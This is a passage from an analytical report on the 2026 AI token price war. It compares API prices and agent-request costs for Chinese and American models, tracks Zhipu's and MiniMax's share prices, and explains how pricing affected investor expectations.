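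DeepSeek's margin is good evidence that its prices covered the cost of serving customers. Xiaomi's giveaway and Alibaba's promotion look more like spending to win users. Even at DeepSeek, falling costs explain only part of the pricing, since V4-Pro remained more expensive than V3.2 and the company raised its "permanent" price in August, after less than three months.

The price cuts may have moved customers between suppliers on the marketplace OpenRouter more than they increased total use. OpenRouter handled 12.96 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the week to 5 April, according to SUFE, and 14.19 trillion in the first week of June, according to Global Times. Volume grew by only 9% over two months in which the price of a leading model fell by 75%. After a cut that large, a seller needs four times the volume to keep revenue level. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's traffic rose to 23.1% by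 late May, according to Caixin.

This may not hold for the whole market, because OpenRouter does not record what developers sell directly to customers. Its weekly totals also vary widely, and the April figure was 31% higher than the week before. Caixin's *The AI Token Takeover in China* (2026) reported in July that demand for tokens was growing far faster than many company executives had expected.

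### MiniMax gives up a price increase

MiniMax released its new flagship model, M3, in early June, after DeepSeek and Xiaomi had cut their prices. M3 can take in a million tokens, and it scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, ahead of GPT-5.5. According to APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, handling a million tokens with M3 costs about a twentieth of what it did with the previous generation, because M3 has a new way of selecting which parts of a long text to process.

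MiniMax launched M3 at half price, charging $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens until 8 June. The full prices were $0.60 and $2.40.

MiniMax also switched from billing by request to billing by token, and customers complained. The two methods can produce very different bills for someone running agents. An Alibaba subscription billed by request cost around 200 yuan ($28.50) a month for up to 90,000 requests, according to The Wire China. At M3's halved price, an agent request like the one described earlier would cost about 0.076 yuan, so 90,000 of them would cost about 6,800 yuan. Few subscribers would use the full allowance on requests of that size, but request billing still gives the heaviest users a large discount and leaves the seller to pay for the computing. Alibaba limited its losses by releasing only a small batch of subscriptions each day, which sold out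 within minutes.

Fuli Luo, who leads Xiaomi's language model team, has warned other developers "against racing to the bottom on pricing", citing a company whose costs had risen while its subscription fees stayed low. Billing by token protects developers from this, but heavy users can end up with much larger bills even when the price per token is falling.

By mid-June, MiniMax had made the half price permanent. M3 cost 2.1 yuan per million input tokens, 0.42 yuan for cached input and 8.4 yuan for output. Input and output rates were double for requests over 512,000 tokens. The price page *MiniMax API* lists the same basic prices for the older M2.7.

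The permanent "halving" thus kept the price that customers had been paying since the launch, and MiniMax earned no less per token on M3 than on M2.7. But it lost the chance to charge twice as much for a better model, which Zhipu had done in the spring. MiniMax could now meet its revenue forecasts only by selling more tokens or more of something else.

Even at half price, M3 was not clearly cheaper than V4-Pro. It cost less for new input (2.1 yuan against 3) but more for output (8.4 yuan against 6), and its cached input cost about 17 times as much. The table compares the cost of the agent request on the three flagships at list prices, excluding MiniMax's separate charge for writing text to the cache.

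| Model | Cost of the request before the cuts | Cost in mid-June |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3.7 cents | 0.64 cents |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.2 cents (planned full price) | 1.1 cents |
| Zhipu GLM-5.1 | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents |

At its planned full price, M3 would have cost more than three times as much as V4-Pro for this work. The permanent discount reduced that to 1.7 times. How much the discount hurt MiniMax's profits depends on what M3 costs to run. If M3 would have earned a 69.4% gross margin at full price, the same as MiniMax's business sales in 2025, it would earn about 39% at half price. The new method of handling long texts could well have made the margin better than that, though mainly on customers who send very long texts.

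### The shares rise apart and fall together

Zhipu's shares initially fell 3.4% and MiniMax's fell 10% after DeepSeek reduced its cached-input price and announced the V4-Pro discount, according to AllMind AI's *Zhipu, Minimax shares sink further as DeepSeek spurs competition concerns*, a summary of a report by Investing.com. Tencent had also just presented a new flagship model, adding to the competition. MiniMax may have fallen further because low running costs were a large part of what it advertised, and DeepSeek was now competing directly on cost.

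Over the next month, the two shares diverged. On 29 May, Zhipu reached HK$1,993 during trading, more than double its close on 1 April. This was a week after DeepSeek made its discount permanent and two days after Xiaomi's cut took effect. MiniMax closed that day at HK$840, about 11% below its mid-April level. Investors seem to have believed that Zhipu could keep charging more for a better model, whatever DeepSeek did. Lee calculated in *From scarcity to execution* that Zhipu, at its high, was worth more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue.

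Then both fell quickly. By 12 June, Zhipu was at HK$1,097, 45% below its high, and MiniMax was at HK$396, 53% below its close on 29 May, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). Lee put the combined loss at more than HK$400 billion. It was about HK$530 billion if measured from Zhipu's intraday high.

MiniMax's decision on the M3 price came during this fall but can't explain most of it, because Zhipu lost almost as much without cutting its prices. If MiniMax had fallen only as far as Zhipu, it would have ended at about HK$462, so its additional loss was about 14%. News that concerned only MiniMax, such as the M3 price and the complaints about billing, is more likely to explain that part. The comparison is rough because it uses a closing price for MiniMax and an intraday high for Zhipu. The gap would probably be larger if both falls were measured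 from close to close.

The price war could also have contributed to the shared part of the fall, if investors began to doubt that any Chinese developer could keep its prices up. But Zhipu's shares set a record in late May, so investors would have had to change their minds several days after the main cuts, with no comparable announcement from DeepSeek in between. Caixin linked the fall to the approaching July lock-up expiries, when some large early investors would be free to sell. During the same two weeks, brokers wrote about a worldwide retreat in technology shares and money moving into very large new listings, and SpaceX went public on 12 June. The general decline was much too small to account for the losses by itself, as the Hang Seng Tech Index had fallen only 8.4% in a month.

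Both companies were also preparing to sell more shares. MiniMax said in late May that it was considering a listing in Shanghai, and Zhipu announced in early June that it wanted to raise 15 billion yuan on the mainland. Lee argues that investors were reconsidering how much time and money the two companies would need to become profitable, and that the premium for owning one of the few listed model developers was fading. Lower token prices delay profitability, but Zhipu's shares were valued at 1,000 times sales and could have fallen a long way without a price cut. Even after the fall, Zhipu was trading at more than nine times its offer price and MiniMax at 2.4 times.

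## Mid-June to August 2026: Zhipu soars while MiniMax sinks

By 12 June, Zhipu and MiniMax shares had each lost about half their value in two weeks. Ten days later, Zhipu's shares had almost tripled to a record HK$2,980, valuing the company at about HK$1.33 trillion ($170 billion). MiniMax's shares kept falling, from HK$396 to HK$222.8 by 13 July. Both companies faced the same cheap competitors, but for a few weeks investors believed that only MiniMax had to match their prices.

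### GLM-5.2 and the suspension of Anthropic's models

Zhipu announced its new flagship, GLM-5.2, on Saturday 13 June. The day before, the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stayed off the market until 1 July. On Monday 15 June, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% and closed 32.8% higher at HK$1,457, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026) also linked the jump to the US order.

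GLM-5.2 could plausibly do some of the work that customers had been giving to American models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model does tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 81.0, up from 62.0 for GLM-5.1 and close to the 85.0 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are Zhipu's own, from its page *GLM 5*. GLM-5.2 could also take in a million tokens, five times as many as its predecessor.

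Zhipu also published the model's weights, so a foreign government or bank could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines without the risk that a later order would cut off access. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Zhipu was courting governments with this argument. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that the American decision to restrict the models "really backfired", because countries such as Singapore and India could no longer be sure what they would be allowed to use.

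Nineteen days without Fable 5 can't have earned Zhipu much directly. Its ARR reached $1 billion in July, which works out to about $52 million over nineteen days. Yet its market value rose by more than $100 billion between 12 and 22 June. That makes sense only if investors expected the order to change foreign customers' buying for years, or were carried away. At its peak, Zhipu was worth about 1,600 times its 2025 revenue and some 12 times the 2030 revenue that JP Morgan had forecast in the spring.

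### Why MiniMax missed the rise

GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output, according to ProPakistani. GLM-5.1 had cost the same, whereas Zhipu had raised prices with each new flagship in the spring. Its pricing power in June meant only that it could keep prices unchanged while DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax accepted less revenue per token.

It could do this because its model was better than theirs. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on its index of model ability, against 44 for both MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Developers had little reason to pay extra for either M3 or V4-Pro, since the two had the same score. With a seven-point lead, Zhipu charged almost four times as much as MiniMax for output and five times as much as DeepSeek.

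Customers' bills could also rise without a change in the list price. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 generated about 43,000 output tokens per task in the index, more than other leading open-weight models. That output costs customers about 19 cents per task, and Zhipu earns more from each additional token, at least until customers notice the total. Zhipu also reported that a new design had cut the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 on texts of a million tokens. Its margin on very long requests therefore probably widened at the old price, though most requests are much shorter.

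A price war among similar models pushes their prices towards the costs of the cheapest seller. A clearly better model avoids this while it stays ahead. JP Morgan based its ratings in August on a similar argument, that the most capable models earn premium prices and are harmed relatively little by weaker, cheaper substitutes. It recommended Zhipu and was neutral on MiniMax, according to 东方财富网's *港股AI大模型双雄重挫逾13% 卖空数据创阶段新高* (2026).

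MiniMax had another weakness that had little to do with token prices. *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解* (吕, 2026), an article for the business outlet Yicai, argues that the company's strategy had long wavered between consumer apps, models that handle images and video, and coding tools. Customers who had just lost Fable 5 wanted the most capable replacement they could get, and M3 was not the obvious one.

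Investors still treated the two companies very differently on 13 July, when AI shares fell across Hong Kong and the mainland. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that MiniMax lost 17% that day, while Zhipu closed almost unchanged at HK$1,645. Two days earlier, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had told staff that the company would spend two years on research towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) and would not chase quick revenue from applications. The steady share price suggests that Zhipu's shareholders accepted this plan.

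By then, though, Zhipu's shares had already fallen 45% from their June high, and no rival had released a better Chinese model or changed its prices much. Anthropic's models had returned on 1 July, which removed part of the reason for the rise. Lock-up expiries and a share placing came in the same weeks, so it is hard to judge how much the models' return contributed to the drop.

### Kimi K3 costs more and still hurts Zhipu

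Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model ranked among the world's top three in Moonshot's own tests and for a time ranked first on the ranking site Arena.AI, ahead of Anthropic's models. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, which was 3.4 times the price of GLM-5.2 and 17 times that of V4-Pro, but less than a third of the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

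K3's price is high partly because the model is so large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 券商中国's *重要调整，今日生效，盘中大涨超20%，AI龙头股异动* (2026), compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2 and 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. All three models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the machines have to hold all of them in memory because the next token may need different ones. GLM-5.2's published weights take up 1.51 terabytes, or two bytes per parameter. Stored the same way, K3 would need about 5.6 terabytes for its weights alone. Moonshot could save space by storing the weights less precisely, but each running copy would still use a lot of fast memory, the price of which had soared.

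Size alone explains little of the $15 price. DeepSeek's average gross margin was about 83%. If V4-Pro's output tokens earned the same margin, a million of them, sold for $0.87, cost DeepSeek about 15 cents to produce. A model 1.75 times as large would cost about 26 cents if cost rose in proportion to size. Even if Moonshot paid ten times as much per token as DeepSeek, it would keep 90% of its price as gross profit. So most of the $15 probably reflected the model's quality. A high price also limits demand, which helps a company that is short of computing power. The analyst Grace Shao told Gordon that Chinese developers were short of computing power, capital and talent.

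Gordon reported that Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days after the launch. The broader market can explain only a little of this, since even the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers chip companies, lost just 1.6%. No one had undercut Zhipu either. K3 was far more expensive than GLM-5.2, so a customer who cared mainly about price had no reason to switch.

The loss makes more sense as a change in what investors expected Zhipu to charge in future. Zhipu had told them that the company with the most intelligent model can set its price, and its shares were valued as if Zhipu would be that company for years. Its lead among Chinese developers had lasted about five weeks. Customers willing to pay several times GLM-5.2's price could now buy a better Chinese model, Moonshot's K3. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, Alibaba's cloud division and the European cloud company Nebius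 quickly announced that they could run it, which gave those customers more places to buy it.

### DeepSeek raises its prices

On 6 August, DeepSeek warned customers to expect a "significant" price increase. It gave the details on 13 August, when it released the finished version of V4-Pro, and the new prices took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. Customers would pay the peak rate from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, and half that rate at other times.

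The old and new V4-Pro prices below come from 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*, and the new V4-Flash prices from TechNode.

| Yuan per million tokens | Before | Off-peak | Peak | Peak price as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 12 |
| V4-Pro, output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 | 4.5 |
| V4-Flash, input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
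| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 |
| V4-Flash, output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

The peak output price of 27 yuan ($3.96) was higher than V4-Pro's April launch price of 24 yuan. The cached input price rose the most, to 12 times its previous level, but remained well below DeepSeek's launch price of 1 yuan.

Sources differ on when DeepSeek's peak pricing began. *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* (Xu, 2026) dates it to mid-July, but Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) describes prices before the August increase as flat. DeepSeek may have announced the July scheme without putting it into effect.

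DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Rai (2026), *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. It had too little computing power to serve its customers and had suffered several outages that year, including one of about four hours on 22 July. It was also raising money and preparing to list its shares, which may have made a higher margin more attractive.

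DeepSeek was using the increase to ration computing, and token costs had little to do with it. The agent request used in earlier sections became 1.9 times as expensive off-peak and 3.9 times as expensive at peak. If DeepSeek had been earning its average margin of 83% on such requests and its costs stayed the same, its margin would rise to about 91% off-peak and 96% at peak. It could lose almost three-quarters of its peak-hour requests without losing revenue. DeepSeek could lower the price again once it had more chips, and some users already hoped it would when new Huawei Ascend chips arrived in quantity.

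Developers who spoke to 刘 complained that V4-Pro now cost as much as similar models. For agents, it cost slightly more than MiniMax's M3 off-peak and more than twice as much at peak. The M3 price in the table is from June, on the assumption that MiniMax hadn't changed it.

| Cost of the agent request | Before 17 August | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.64 cents | 1.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
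| MiniMax M3 | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents |

M3 had become the cheaper of the two without MiniMax changing its price. The same request still cost 3.7 times as much at Zhipu as at DeepSeek off-peak, down from seven times.

Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called the increase a break from the long price war among Chinese developers. Price cutting continued outside China, where OpenAI had just lowered its prices.

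### The shares rise on the warning

The days after DeepSeek's warning provide some of the best evidence that rivals' prices moved these shares. On the morning of 7 August, MiniMax was up 22% at HK$363.6 and Zhipu was up 16% at HK$1,264. 每日经济新闻's *大模型双雄，大涨！MINIMAX涨22.34%，智谱涨16.28%* (2026) linked the gains to the coming price increase, which analysts read as a sign that competition was moving away from price alone. Goldman Sachs had also just raised its end-2026 forecast for the combined ARR of Chinese AI models from $10 billion to $13 billion.

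MiniMax had already gained more than 17% on 6 August, but the cause of that gain is less clear. The company joined Stock Connect, which lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares, that day, and had published the weights of its new video model, H3, three days earlier. Some of the mainland buying may have continued on 7 August, but it can't explain Zhipu's gain.

MiniMax rose more than Zhipu, as one would expect, since M3 was V4-Pro's closest competitor on both ability and price. JP Morgan took the same view and attributed MiniMax's recent good news mainly to outside causes, such as price increases by its main rivals.

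### Both shares fall on 18 August

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and kept the price at GLM-5.2's level for the time being. The new model had the same 753 billion parameters, and all of the improvement came from training the existing model further. 吕 said investors had hoped for a larger flagship. Goldman Sachs called GLM-5.3 another major leap for Chinese AI but remained neutral on the shares, while JP Morgan thought the model had strengthened Zhipu's defences against competitors.

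Both stocks fell sharply on Tuesday 18 August, the day after DeepSeek's new prices took effect. By midday Zhipu was down 16.6%, having touched HK$1,000, and MiniMax was down 12.2% at around HK$293. 吕's article dates the fall to 19 August, which must be a mistake, because Yicai published the article on the afternoon of the 18th and Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *港股「大模型雙雄」大幅走低* (2026) had reported the fall that morning. Zhipu had by then lost about two-thirds of its value since June, and MiniMax 78% since March.

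One explanation in 吕's article is that Zhipu was still too expensive. GLM-5.2 cost about 2.2 times as much as V4-Pro at its new off-peak price, which matches the ratio of their output prices ($4.40 against $1.98). But it had cost about five times as much before 17 August, so the price gap had just shrunk by more than half, which makes it an unlikely reason for Zhipu's shares to fall.

It becomes a better reason when the models' quality is also compared. Artificial Analysis gave the finished V4-Pro a score of 53. In June, the preview version had scored 44 and GLM-5.2 had scored 51. If the scores are comparable across the two months, DeepSeek had gone from seven points behind GLM-5.2 to two points ahead. Even after raising its price, it still charged less than half as much as Zhipu outside peak hours. Zhipu had lost much of the justification for its higher price and was now asking customers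 to pay extra for GLM-5.3's improvements alone.

The same comparison can't explain MiniMax's fall, because M3 had just become cheaper to use than V4-Pro, though it was now further behind in ability. The other explanations apply to both companies. Developers were releasing new models almost weekly, and Grok 4.6, the finished V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a new Qwen model all came out in the second week of August. A lead that might last only a week or two is worth little to shareholders, even if the leader can charge a good price during that time. Some investors also didn't want to buy before the half-year results. The scarcity of listed AI developers, which had supported both shares since January, was also ending, as OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to go public and Moonshot was preparing a Hong Kong listing.

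Some traders had bet on a fall before it came. On 14 August, the day of GLM-5.3's release, short sellers (who sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) sold HK$1.16 billion of Zhipu's shares, the most since 9 July. They had been selling more than a million MiniMax shares a day since 6 August.

Both shares rose when DeepSeek, the cheapest rival, warned of a large price increase, but they did not keep all their gains, which suggests that cheap rivals were not the only thing holding them down. By 18 August investors had known about the increase for twelve days and its exact size for five, so share prices already reflected it. The fall that day must have come mostly from something else. It cancelled Zhipu's gain, as the low of HK$1,000 was slightly below the price of about HK$1,040 before the warning. MiniMax, at HK$293, kept part of its rise from around HK$254. DeepSeek's higher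 prices may have helped MiniMax more, but its entry into Stock Connect would have had the same effect.

The events of July and August therefore fit a broader version of the price-war explanation better than the simplest one. In the broader version, investors were losing confidence that either company could stay far enough ahead to set its own prices, and a rival could damage that confidence with a better model as easily as with a cheaper one. The simplest version, in which the shares fall when a rival gets cheaper and rise when it gets more expensive, doesn't explain why Zhipu's worst two days came after the launch of a more expensive model.

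The daily movements don't fit even that account neatly. On 21 August, Zhipu rose more than 10% and MiniMax more than 14% during the afternoon. China Fund News' *港股大模型“双雄”，突然大涨* (2026) identified only two possible triggers, GLM-5.3's appearance on a national computing platform and a new MiniMax design tool. It also cited Bohai Securities, which believed that China's leading developers now had the power to set prices and were reversing the industry's low-price competition.

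## OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, July to November 2026

While DeepSeek was raising its prices in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were lowering theirs, so the gap between Chinese and American prices shrank. In July, OpenAI's flagship cost almost seven times as much per million output tokens as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. By October, OpenAI was selling a newer model at 2.3 times Zhipu's price, and its smallest model cost less than DeepSeek's.

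MiniMax and Zhipu were both exposed to these price cuts. MiniMax earned most of its revenue outside mainland China, where customers were free to choose American models. Zhipu charged several times as much as DeepSeek and MiniMax, so it could call itself cheap only while American models cost far more.

### Cuts to models already on sale

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three sizes: Sol (the flagship), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. On 30 July, the company cut the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Subscription fees for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex did not change, but Luna and Terra used up less of a subscriber's allowance than before.

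OpenAI kept Sol's price unchanged until 21 August, when it cut input prices by 20% and output prices by a third, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The cut was temporary, initially lasting until at least 21 November, and OpenAI later extended it to the end of November. Willison (2026) quoted the old GPT-5.6 prices below from the June announcement.

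| Date | Model | Old price per million tokens (input / output) | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 | −80% |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 | −20% |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 / $10.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 | None; planned rise to $3 / $15 dropped |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 | −20% / −33%, temporary |

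Anthropic's entry in the table is a cancelled price increase. Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, came out in June at an introductory price that was due to rise by half on 1 September. On 10 August Anthropic made the introductory price permanent, according to the changelog in its *Claude Sonnet 5*. It gave no reason, but The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* pointed out that the decision came less than two weeks after OpenAI's cuts. Customers kept paying the launch price, as they did after MiniMax's permanent "halving" of M3.

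The introductory price also saved customers less than the one-third cut in the price per token. Willison noted that Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6. Its $2 and $10 are therefore equivalent to $2.60 and $13 on the older model, which cost $3 and $15, so the saving was about 13%. At the planned price, the same text would have cost 30% more than before.

Google offered Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price for a limited time, and in August 吕 listed the offer among the American responses to open-weight models. Luna's new price was also below the $0.25 and $1.50 that Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison soon moved one of his demonstration sites from the Google model to Luna. Anthropic did not cut the price of its smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and was still charging $1 and $5 for it in the autumn. Haiku's input price had been the same as Luna's and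 was now five times as high.

### New models at lower prices

Most of the later price cuts came with new models, and headlines often overstated them. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July, it was usually compared with Fable 5, the company's most expensive public model. Opus 5 came close to Fable 5's performance at half the price per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. But it cost the same as Opus 4.8, the weaker model it replaced, so only customers who switched from Fable 5 paid half as much per token.

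The "permanent 50% cut" that Chinese investors read about in September also referred to the prices of new models. Eastmoney's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released the GPT-6 series on 23 September and permanently halved its API prices. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September, probably because of the time difference, and gives their prices as half those of the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. The older models did not get cheaper, and on 31 October OpenAI was still charging business customers $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

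| Date | New model | Price (input / output) | Model it replaced | Old price | Change in output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | None |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | −20% |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | −50% |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | −58% |
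| By 31 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | −58% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | −20% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | −20% |

Comparing prices by model name hides a price increase, because Sol was OpenAI's flagship in the GPT-5.6 series but only its second-best model in GPT-6. The new flagship, Astra, launched on 3 September at $10 for input and $50 for output. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, observed that these prices matched Fable 5's. A customer who always bought OpenAI's best model therefore saw the output price rise from $20 to $50 in September, then fall to $40 in November. Both American companies also charged more for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode at twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed, and OpenAI introduced similar terms for Sol on the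 day it cut Luna's price.

Cutting the price of an existing model reduces a developer's revenue the same day, while launching a cheaper model reduces it only as customers switch. The two affect Zhipu in nearly the same way, because a customer choosing a supplier in October could buy GPT-6 Sol at $10 regardless of what OpenAI still charged for its predecessor.

Cached input prices fell further than the headline prices. Anthropic charged $1.00 per million cached tokens on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1, although the two models had the same input and output prices, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). It reduced the cached price again to $0.20 on Fable 5.2. OpenAI halved its cached price from $0.20 on GPT-6 Sol to $0.10 on GPT-6.1 Sol. These changes got little attention but made a large difference to anyone running agents.

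### How far the gap closed

The next table pairs American and Chinese models by their place in each developer's range and compares their output prices. The July prices predate OpenAI's first cut and include the figures Gordon collected for Fable 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. The October column uses DeepSeek's off-peak rates and assumes the Chinese flagships' prices had not changed since August.

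| Pair (American / Chinese) | July | Ratio | October | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, then 5.1 / Kimi K3 | $50 / $15 | 3.3 | $50 / $15 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Sol / GLM-5.2, then 5.3 | $30 / $4.40 | 6.8 | $10 / $4.40 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Sol / DeepSeek V4-Pro | $30 / $0.87 | 34 | $10 / $1.98 | 5.1 |
| Sonnet 5 / GLM-5.2, then 5.3 | $10 / $4.40 | 2.3 | $10 / $4.40 | 2.3 |
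| GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-6 Luna / DeepSeek V4-Flash | $6 / $0.28 | 21 | $0.50 / $0.66 | 0.8 |

The price gap closed most among the cheapest models, where OpenAI's price went from 21 times DeepSeek's to below it. Eastmoney's prices for the new small models from Zhipu and MiniMax convert to about $0.41 and $0.59 per million output tokens, so GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50, was midway between them. At the top of the market, the price ratio had not changed by October. Fable 5.2 reduced it to 2.7 in November, if K3 still cost $15.

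DeepSeek did almost as much as OpenAI to narrow the price gap between Sol and V4-Pro. OpenAI cut Sol's output price to a third of its previous level, while DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's off-peak price to 2.3 times its previous level. Together these changes reduced the ratio of Sol's price to V4-Pro's by a factor of almost seven. During DeepSeek's peak hours the ratio was only 2.5, and DeepSeek's increase accounted for more of the change than OpenAI's cut.

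The price ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. The most quoted comparison in July, Fable 5 against V4-Pro, gave a ratio of 57, but those models differed greatly in ability. Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 are probably a fairer match, since their developers reported results near those of Opus 4.8 for both. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) also compares these two. GLM-5.2 cost a bit less than half as much as Sonnet 5 in July, and the ratio was the same in October. If Anthropic had raised the price of Sonnet 5 as planned, the ratio would have risen to 3.4.

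Zhipu's price advantage over OpenAI almost disappeared for agent requests. The costs below are at list prices for the agent request used in earlier sections, which has 100,000 input tokens, 90,000 of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens. The July costs for Sol and Luna are estimates based on August pricing, when cached input cost a tenth of the normal input price.

| Model family | July | Late November |
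|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable (5, then 5.2) | 29 cents | 17.8 cents |
| OpenAI Sol (GPT-5.6, then GPT-6.2) | 15.5 cents | 4.9 cents |
| Zhipu flagship (GLM-5.2, then 5.3) | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
| OpenAI Luna (GPT-5.6, then GPT-6) | 3.1 cents | 0.29 cents |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.64 cents | 1.3 cents off-peak, 2.5 cents at peak |

OpenAI's second-best model went from more than three times Zhipu's price to 6% above it. The real difference would be somewhat larger, since OpenAI charges 25% extra for new text that the customer wants cached. Luna went from almost three times M3's price to about a quarter of it.

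A smaller price gap also makes switching less worthwhile. Suppose an American company spent $1 million a year on output from GPT-5.6 Sol at its July price. The same number of tokens from GLM-5.2 would have cost $147,000, a saving of $853,000. After moving to GPT-6 Sol, the company would spend $333,000, and switching to Zhipu would save only $187,000. Switching would still require as much testing and legal review as before. It would also carry the same risk to the company's reputation, which an analyst at the research firm Gartner cited as a risk of admitting to using a Chinese model. To remain as cheap relative to OpenAI's Sol as in July, Zhipu would have had to cut its output price from $4.40 to about $1.47.

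The Japanese broker Daiwa's index of token prices across the market had fallen about 25% since Daiwa began covering the sector in August, according to Zhitong Finance's *大和：中国AI Token价格战或重塑行业价值分配 短期看好IaaS相关企业* (2026), published on 5 November. OpenAI's average list price, blended across several regions, had fallen about 31% and Anthropic's about 47%. Daiwa concluded that Chinese models were still cheaper on average but no longer reliably better value, because the American companies had cut prices while making their models more capable.

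The 47% figure is surprising, since none of Anthropic's main input or output prices fell by more than 20% in those months. Only the price of cached input on its top model did. Daiwa's average must therefore depend heavily on cached input or on which models it counts. The broker attributed the fall in token prices mainly to new low-priced models and more efficient computing. Such an average can fall without a price cut. If a developer sells two models at $50 and $10, its average is $30, and adding a third at $1 lowers it to about $20.

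However, customers who move to the cheaper model pay less per token, and Daiwa expected this shift to slow developers' ARR growth for a while.

### Price per token and cost per task

The ratios above compare prices per token, but the cost of a task is that price times the number of tokens the model uses, which varies widely between models. A model may write long intermediate reasoning before it answers, or fail and have to start again. Many models also let the customer choose how much reasoning effort the model uses. According to OpenAI's rate card for businesses, more effort does not change the price per token but can change the total cost.

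GLM-5.2, for example, used about 43,000 output tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. GPT-6 Sol costs 2.3 times as much per output token, so its output would cost less if it did the same task in fewer than 19,000 tokens. Fable 5, at $50, would need to use fewer than 3,800.

OpenAI used this argument when it introduced its most expensive model, writing in *GPT-6 Astra* that it had trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI estimated that its best Astra setup beat its best Sol setup at about 57% lower cost per task, according to CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing*. If both figures are right, Astra used about a sixth as many tokens. One coding test chosen by the seller may not represent other work, but the result shows that a model with a higher token price can cost less per task.

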